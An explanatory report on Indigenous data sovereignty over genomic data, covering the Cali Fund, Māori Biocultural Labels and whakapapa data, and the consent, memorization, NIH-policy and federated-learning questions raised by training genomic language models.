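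At a 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, governments agreed to create a fund to which companies could contribute if they profit from sequence data, which negotiators call "digital sequence information". Contributions are voluntary, with a suggested rate of 1% of a company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue. The Cali Fund had collected US$7,085 by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026), the fund had been operating since February 2025, and its intended contributors include pharmaceutical, cosmetics, biotechnology and breeding firms.

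Governments met again at COP17 in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. In a letter titled *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the COP17 Presidency asked ministers to settle whether a company should pay on all its revenue or only on revenue from products that use sequence data, and whether payouts should begin now or wait for a better formula. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts, with the fund still "nearly empty".

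The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and proposed a working group to report to the next conference, in 2028. It also invited views on what counts as "direct and indirect use" of sequence data, which could matter to companies that train models on public databases. Under the draft, the fund could make payments before the 2028 conference adopts a formula only if it reached $150 million, more than 20,000 times what it had collected.

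Half of any payout would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, but only a tenth of that half would go to those in developed countries. Māori would therefore share 5% of the fund with communities in countries such as Australia and Canada, which would be $7.5 million for all of them if the fund reached $150 million. The treaty offers Māori no control over who downloads a sequence and, as of late 2026, practically no money.

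### Returning data when copies remain

Kukutai and Black also want institutions to return data to the communities it came from, which they call rematriation. They compare this with museums returning human remains and cultural objects, but recognize that a public database, unlike a museum, can return a genome and still keep a copy. Communities would also need computing infrastructure, expertise and security to look after the data.

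In the moa case, the return gave the guardians a copy of the data and a formal place in the record, so scientists who want to act responsibly can now consult them. The guardians cannot stop others from using the data, however, and withdrawing the GenBank entry would not delete copies already downloaded. Governance is much more effective for unreleased data. Rawlence, for example, is working with a New Zealand research institute to sequence all nine moa species, and Māori control will depend largely on where the researchers first deposit those genomes.

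The repository continues to take in new data. Finn, Wellenreuther and colleagues placed the yellowtail kingfish genome there under controlled access, as they report in *The Complete Chromosome‐Level Genome and Mitogenome Assembly of Seriola lalandi lalandi*. Kukutai and Black want international researchers who sequence New Zealand samples to do the same, and they ask journals to offer alternatives to mandatory open data.

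### Biocultural Labels

When data are already public, a community can at least attach its wishes to the record. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, an earlier commentary in Science, Kukutai (2024) describes Biocultural Labels, ten digital tags that Māori and American researchers designed together. A community uses them to state where data came from and how it expects the data to be used. The "Consent verified" label means that the community has set consent conditions. A community can also use "Open to commercialization" to invite business proposals and "Multiple communities" to warn that more than one group has rights in the data.

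Three tribes have applied the labels to a nationally important database of plants, fungi and microbes. Another tribe has put a provenance label on environmental DNA samples that a commercial laboratory collected for a national monitoring project. The Aotearoa Genomic Data Repository can also display the labels. Software can read them, so they can stay attached to data as metadata.

The labels were developed from Traditional Knowledge Labels, which serve the same purpose for cultural material. For example, the Passamaquoddy tribe of northeastern North America has labelled wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. A label does not block downloads, so it depends on users being willing to comply. Kukutai writes that Traditional Knowledge Labels are not legally enforceable, and that some of the tools she describes may be at the "soft" end of data rights, as opposed to formal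 "hard" law.

Kukutai gives a firmer example in Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that has built speech software for the Māori language. Anyone who wants access to its programming interface must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for surveillance or for mining Māori data. The agreement works because Te Hiku can refuse access to people who won't sign, whereas nobody can make that demand of someone downloading from GenBank. Kukutai also notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She thinks Māori communities themselves may be the best defence.

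### When does information become whakapapa data?

A community must know which of its data are genealogical before it can label or restrict them. In *If It Don't Talk, It's Not Whakapapa Data*, Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai (2026) asked 23 members of Ngāti Tiipa, a Māori kinship group near the mouth of the Waikato River, which data count as genealogical. The participants ranged from young adults to people in their eighties. Ella Pēpi Tarapa-Dewes, a descendant of Ngāti Tiipa, ran two gatherings in November and December 2024.

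At the first gathering, participants read coroner's records about their ancestors and explained which parts they considered whakapapa data. Tarapa-Dewes drew three themes from the discussion. At the second gathering, participants checked these themes and applied them to five more scenarios: Māori Land Court records, tribal membership registration, a website about Māori meeting grounds, the AncestryDNA website and a supermarket trial of facial recognition.

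Each theme is a kind of connection. Whakapapa data can connect people to their relatives, living and dead, to the spiritual realm, and to the natural world and ancestral places, including rivers and mountains that participants regard as ancestors.

The coroner's records show how this happens. One participant worked out from the surnames and ages that several people in the file were siblings. A younger participant then asked whether a woman in the file was the sister of an elder sitting with them, and she was. A stranger would have seen only names and ages. Participants took a similar view of images of moko kauae, the chin tattoos worn by Māori women. One said that without the family's story, "it's just a tattoo". Kukutai had already written about such technologies in a 2025 commentary in *Science*. Scoop's *Māori Concerns About Misuse Of Facial Recognition Technology Highlighted In Science*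 quotes the commentary as calling for "more, rather than less, protection" of highly sensitive data.

Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai treat human DNA as plainly whakapapa data because it carries explicit information about kinship. They state this premise in the study's introduction, and the gatherings did not test it. The three themes came from one community's discussion of one set of records, so other Māori groups might define whakapapa data differently.

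The study is most useful on how combining data changes them. It cites the American police investigation that led to Joseph DeAngelo, the Golden State Killer. Investigators used a genetic database to find relatives about as close to him as third cousins, then narrowed the search with ordinary genealogical research. In 2023 New Zealand's police and a government research institute began a trial of the same method on unsolved cases.

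This is a serious difficulty for labels because a community writes each one for a single dataset, usually with foreseeable uses in mind, but sensitive information may appear only when someone joins that dataset to another. Communities control the wording of their labels through an online hub, so they could presumably revise them later. But they would first have to learn about the new use, and a revised label might never reach people who had already downloaded the data.

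The Aotearoa repository's procedure works better because its kaitiaki judge a particular project at a particular time and can require the researcher to report changes. But it still relies on applicants to disclose what they plan to link. The repository also excludes human data, so human genomes would need a separate institution. Kukutai and Black point to the Native BioData Consortium as one model. Indigenous scientists and tribal members lead this repository, which is on the land of the Cheyenne River Sioux.

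The findings also complicate Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai's starting strategy of concentrating protection on the most precious data. If an ordinary record can become whakapapa data once someone with the right knowledge reads it, no list drawn up in advance will be complete. A rule broad enough to catch everything that might qualify would cover almost any record about Māori people or places. Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai would let families and kinship groups decide which data qualify, and they call for more research on how this could work when outside organisations hold the data.

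## Training machine learning models on Indigenous genomic data

The 2020 paper does not discuss machine learning, so applying its recommendations to trained models extends its argument. Later authors and US rules have made the connection. For example, *Health technology design considerations specific to Indigenous Data Sovereignty and implementation science* warns that technologies such as machine learning may outpace guidelines for their responsible use in American Indian and Alaska Native communities.

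A genomic language model learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. During training, the model receives part of a DNA sequence and predicts the next letter. The training software compares the prediction with the real letter, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right letter more likely. After training, the developers can delete the sequences and keep only the parameters. Evo 2, an open model, has versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. Every sequence contributes to adjusting the same shared parameters, so no group of them belongs to a particular person or species. This makes the demands in the 2020 paper harder to apply to a model than to a database.

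### Consent to training and the record of origin

For most existing genomes, training a model is a secondary use. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty in Genomics and Human Genetics* (Halmai, Taitingfong and colleagues, 2025), a review that Garrison co-wrote, notes in its abstract that researchers collected and reused much of the genomic data about Indigenous Peoples without getting communities' informed consent or returning any benefits to them. Old datasets are also becoming more useful to developers. NIH (2026) announced in October that it was working with the US Department of Energy and the research organisation Biohub to prepare existing biomedical data for training models of human biology.

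Asking for new consent would help, but deciding what it should cover is difficult. Developers may train a general-purpose model once, and other people may then use it to design DNA, interpret a patient's mutations or infer ancestry. The Havasupai would presumably have given different answers about those uses. A community would have to decide whether to allow training, whether the developers may release the model, and what others may do with it. It could enforce limits on later use only if somebody controlled access to the model.

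Provenance is also a problem. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, describe the training set for Evo 2 as more than 8.8 trillion letters of DNA from public sources, including bacterial genomes, sequences from environmental samples, and genomes of more complex organisms from two large public collections. The US centre that runs one of these collections also maintains GenBank, which holds the little bush moa genome. They organise their description by type of organism and source database, and name no Indigenous population. They describe the human data used to train another model, Nucleotide Transformer, just as broadly.

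These descriptions don't show which Indigenous peoples' genomes are in current training sets, or that there are none. The Evo 2 training set is public, so a community could search it for a particular sequence, but it would first have to know that the sequence existed and where scientists had deposited it. Biocultural Labels don't solve this, because a model trained only on DNA letters doesn't use the labels, and its parameters don't retain them.

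### Removing data, and what a model remembers

Before training, developers can remove a community's data by deleting the files. Afterwards, the only certain method is to retrain the model without them, which can be very expensive. Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters so that the model behaves more as if it had not been trained on the data. These methods are cheaper, but it is hard to confirm that they have worked, because the ideal comparison is with the retrained model the developers were trying to avoid building. Neither approach changes copies that other people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy of an open model can also train it further on the data its developers left out.

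The 2020 paper calls only for a way to remove data before analysis, not afterward. How much this omission matters depends partly on whether models reproduce the sequences they were trained on.

Mao and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on DNA from plasmids and from viruses that infect bacteria. They gave the model 300 or 500 letters of a sequence and had it generate the next 5,000 repeatedly. When at least eight continuations of the same prompt were nearly identical, they treated the group as possible memorization and compared it with a separate part of the training data. Of 888 such groups, 85 contained a match of at least 500 letters. Many of those matches could instead be due to the long stretches of DNA that related viruses and plasmids share. Stricter filters left 22 matches. After they excluded any that resembled sequences in the collection that supplied the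 prompts, four remained, from two regions of the training data.

That is a small yield from about 2.7 million attempted continuations, but it shows that extraction is possible. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) found far more leakage when they fine-tuned models, that is, trained them further on a small dataset. They used 1,000 short sequences at a time and planted 100 random sequences among them, some once and others up to 20 times. They then gave each model the start of a planted sequence and tried to recover the rest.

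When the surrounding data was real DNA, the researchers recovered every planted sequence from Evo, the 7-billion-parameter predecessor of Evo 2, including those planted only once. The recovery rate for a much smaller model built for the study rose from about 10% for sequences planted once to between 88% and 100% for those planted 20 times. The researchers recovered only about 12% to 15% of sequences from DNABERT-2, which learns by filling in hidden letters, however often a sequence appeared.

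Neither team tried to extract an identifiable person's genome, and Nemecek and colleagues assumed an attacker who already had part of the sequence. But a hospital or community repository that adapted a large model to its own few thousand records would be much closer to their experiment than to Mao and colleagues' test of Evo 2, so the lower figure is weak evidence that its records would be safe.

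Leaks of human DNA are unusually serious because people can't replace their genomes and share much of them with relatives. Nemecek and colleagues cite an estimate that a genealogy database covering about 2% of a population is enough to identify nearly anyone in that population through a third cousin or closer relative. One defence, differential privacy, adds measured noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Nemecek and colleagues also cite evidence that family relationships weaken this protection when its designers assumed that records were independent. This could matter a good deal in a small community where many participants are related.

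A model that leaked none of its training data would still not meet the main demand in the 2020 paper. The Havasupai could have objected just as strongly to a model of schizophrenia or migration that revealed none of their data.

### Whom the US rules protect

The NIH has gone furthest in classifying trained models. In March 2025, its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* classified generative models trained on the agency's controlled-access human data, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives". This puts the models under the same agreement as the data. Researchers may train such models if the NIH approves the use, but they may share them only with other approved users and may not keep them after the project closes. They also may not enter the data into public AI tools.

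Deleting the whole model is a crude way to remove data from it, but it works if everyone complies. But the NIH makes that decision, and it does so when the project ends. A Tribe that changed its mind halfway through would gain no new right to have the model deleted.

In May 2025, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* called the restriction a pause and asked for advice on preventing models from memorising and leaking data. The request closed that July. NIH's *Comment Form*, last updated in June 2026, gives no result.

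In December 2025 NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy on controlled access, which would require researchers it funds to protect 11 types of human data, including genomes. They could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly consented and an institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it. The NIH cites participants' privacy and national security as its reasons. Repositories would have to restrict sharing with "countries of concern", a term from a Justice Department rule on Americans' sensitive data.

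Communities have a much smaller role in the proposal. It lists "group harm" among the considerations for data types that are not on the protected list, but genomes are on that list. The requirements for opening genomic data involve the individual and an institution, but not separate approval by a Tribe. Yet NIH recognises Tribal sovereignty in its report on engaging Tribal Nations about data sharing. The proposal also excludes non-human data and would remove non-human genomes from NIH's existing genomic policy, so it offers no protection for genomic data from the plants and animals that concern Kukutai and Black.

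NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 responses. None of the organisations named in its table of contents is a Tribal government, although Joseph Yracheta of the Native BioData Consortium co-signed one response. Jessica Turner of Ohio State University rejected the security rationale, writing, "Human subjects research data is not a national security issue." Lucina Uddin of UCLA objected that scientists in poorly funded settings could not readily meet the security standards, an objection that could also apply to a small Tribal repository. The American Medical Informatics Association asked the NIH to address datasets derived from other datasets, and analysis that leaves data where they are.

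The proposal has had no result so far. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, describes it as still under consideration.

### Why a community might want to take part

Keeping Indigenous data out of a model can harm Indigenous patients if doctors later use the model to make decisions. Boscarino, Cartwright and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning and Indigenous genomic data sovereignty*, argue that under-representation can make models less accurate and less useful for these patients. For example, a harmless variant that is common in one community may be missing from the training data. A model that has learned to treat unfamiliar variants as possibly harmful could then flag it as a cause of disease.

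Research on rare diseases supports the general mechanism. In *Federated Learning for the pathogenicity annotation of genetic variants*, Montalvo, Requena and colleagues write that tools trained on limited central databases often perform poorly on new groups of patients. They report that only about 40% of patients get a molecular diagnosis. They did not measure accuracy among Indigenous patients, though, and the size of any gap probably varies across tasks and peoples.

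Adding more Indigenous participants may not close the gap either. The All of Us research program recruited many Native individuals but still represents Tribal communities poorly, so a model trained on its data could serve those communities badly even if the number of Native participants looks representative.

Benefit sharing is also harder to define for a model than for a product made from one plant. Removing one community's sequences from a training set of trillions of DNA letters might barely change the model's overall performance, so a payment based on measured contribution would be tiny. But the same sequences might be essential to a diagnostic tool for that community, so communities may want to negotiate for access to useful tools as well as royalties.

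### Federated learning

Boscarino and colleagues propose federated learning as a way for communities to contribute without giving up their data. Several data holders train one model together, exchanging model parameters while keeping their own records. Keolu Fox, who wrote *The Illusion of Inclusion*, co-authored the proposal.

Montalvo and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a central server sends a copy of the model to each participant. The participants train their copies on their own records and return the updated parameters. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to those from larger datasets, and sends out the new model for another round. Montalvo and colleagues ran 200 rounds.

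Suppose that three repositories hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, and that after one round they return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for a particular parameter. The server calculates:

(1,000 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.4 + 6,000 × 0.5) ÷ 10,000 = 0.44

If the smallest repository leaves and the other two return the same values in the next round, the average becomes 4,200 ÷ 9,000, or about 0.467. But those two repositories began the round with a model that the smallest had already helped to train, so leaving stops its future contributions without removing its earlier ones. Keeping the data in the repository is still better than releasing it, because the community can reconsider taking part before every round, much as an individual can under dynamic consent.

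The weights also affect how much each participant influences the model. If the server weighted all three repositories equally, the first average would be about 0.367, noticeably closer to the smallest repository's value. Weighting by size is statistically sensible, but a small people will usually have a small repository, and therefore less influence. Montalvo and colleagues, working with data on large DNA deletions, left one institution out of the federated training to avoid bias because it held about 90% of the records.

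Montalvo and colleagues divided a public database by the institution that had submitted each variant, then compared federated training with training on the pooled data. The federated models were generally at least as accurate. The researchers also cite a simulation of risk prediction for Crohn's disease in which federated models outperformed separate local ones, even when ten participants each had very little data. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations, and none involved Indigenous repositories negotiating over real records.

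### What federation leaves unsolved

Parameters can reveal something about the data behind them. In the invented example, an outsider who knew the size of each repository and the averages before and after the smallest one left could calculate the value it had sent. The weighted total fell from 4,400 to 4,200, and dividing the difference by that repository's 1,000 records gives 0.2. With real models, the other repositories' values would change between rounds, so the result would be less exact. The finished model could also memorise sequences, as could a model trained in a single place.

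The NIH's March 2025 notice treats the parameters of a generative model trained on controlled-access NIH data as derived from that data, and restricts who may receive them. This exposes the same weakness in federated learning, whose supporters emphasise that only parameters move between sites. If the partners in a federated project trained a generative model partly on such data, they would apparently all need to be approved users.

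Someone also has to choose what the model is for. Montalvo and colleagues cite a study that used federated learning to predict people's ancestry from their DNA. A community could keep every record on its own land and still help build a tool for the kind of research that the Havasupai opposed.

*Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* makes a stronger political claim, that federated learning "reverses the colonial flow" because the model travels to the data and the raw data stay where they are. This seems too optimistic, because what the model learns from the data goes back to the server, and whoever runs the server may end up with the valuable product. The community would need a contract that settled who owns the model, who may use it and what happens if a participant leaves. The formal benefit-sharing agreements that the 2020 paper calls for would fit here if they covered models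 as well as discoveries.

Federation also requires local computers and people who can run them. The Open Source Initiative's *Sovereign by Design* cites the Native BioData Consortium, which physically isolates its data, as an example of Indigenous control, and recommends federated training as one way to build sovereign data systems. But the consortium has lost much of its funding for this work. It was the main recipient of a $7 million NIH-funded grant for a Tribal data repository, according to Buffalo's Fire's *South Dakota tribes seek restoration of funding for Eagle Butte genetics lab* (2025). The funding ended in March 2025, after the NIH halted COVID-19 research. Five South Dakota tribes have asked Congress to restore it.

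### Māori safeguards for AI

In October 2025, Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of a group of New Zealand tribal leaders concerned with data, published a framework for protecting Māori data used in AI. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), the framework calls for regular bias checks, clear accountability, transparency about algorithms, and the ability to change or leave a system that proves prejudiced. Te Kāhui Raraunga also wants an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that government agencies use.

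RNZ quotes Kirikowhai Mikaere, the organisation's lead technician, and Rāhui Papa, its chair, but does not mention Kukutai. The framework's subject alone is not a good reason to credit her with it.

The safeguards cover AI in general and are aimed mainly at government agencies, but Mikaere's complaint about consent applies directly to genomes. She said that people had provided data without really giving permission for its use in developing AI, and that those using it should ask for free, prior consent. The framework is less help to someone who wants their genome removed from a model already trained on it. An agency that abandons a biased system stops using it to make decisions, but the model's parameters still exist unless someone deletes them.
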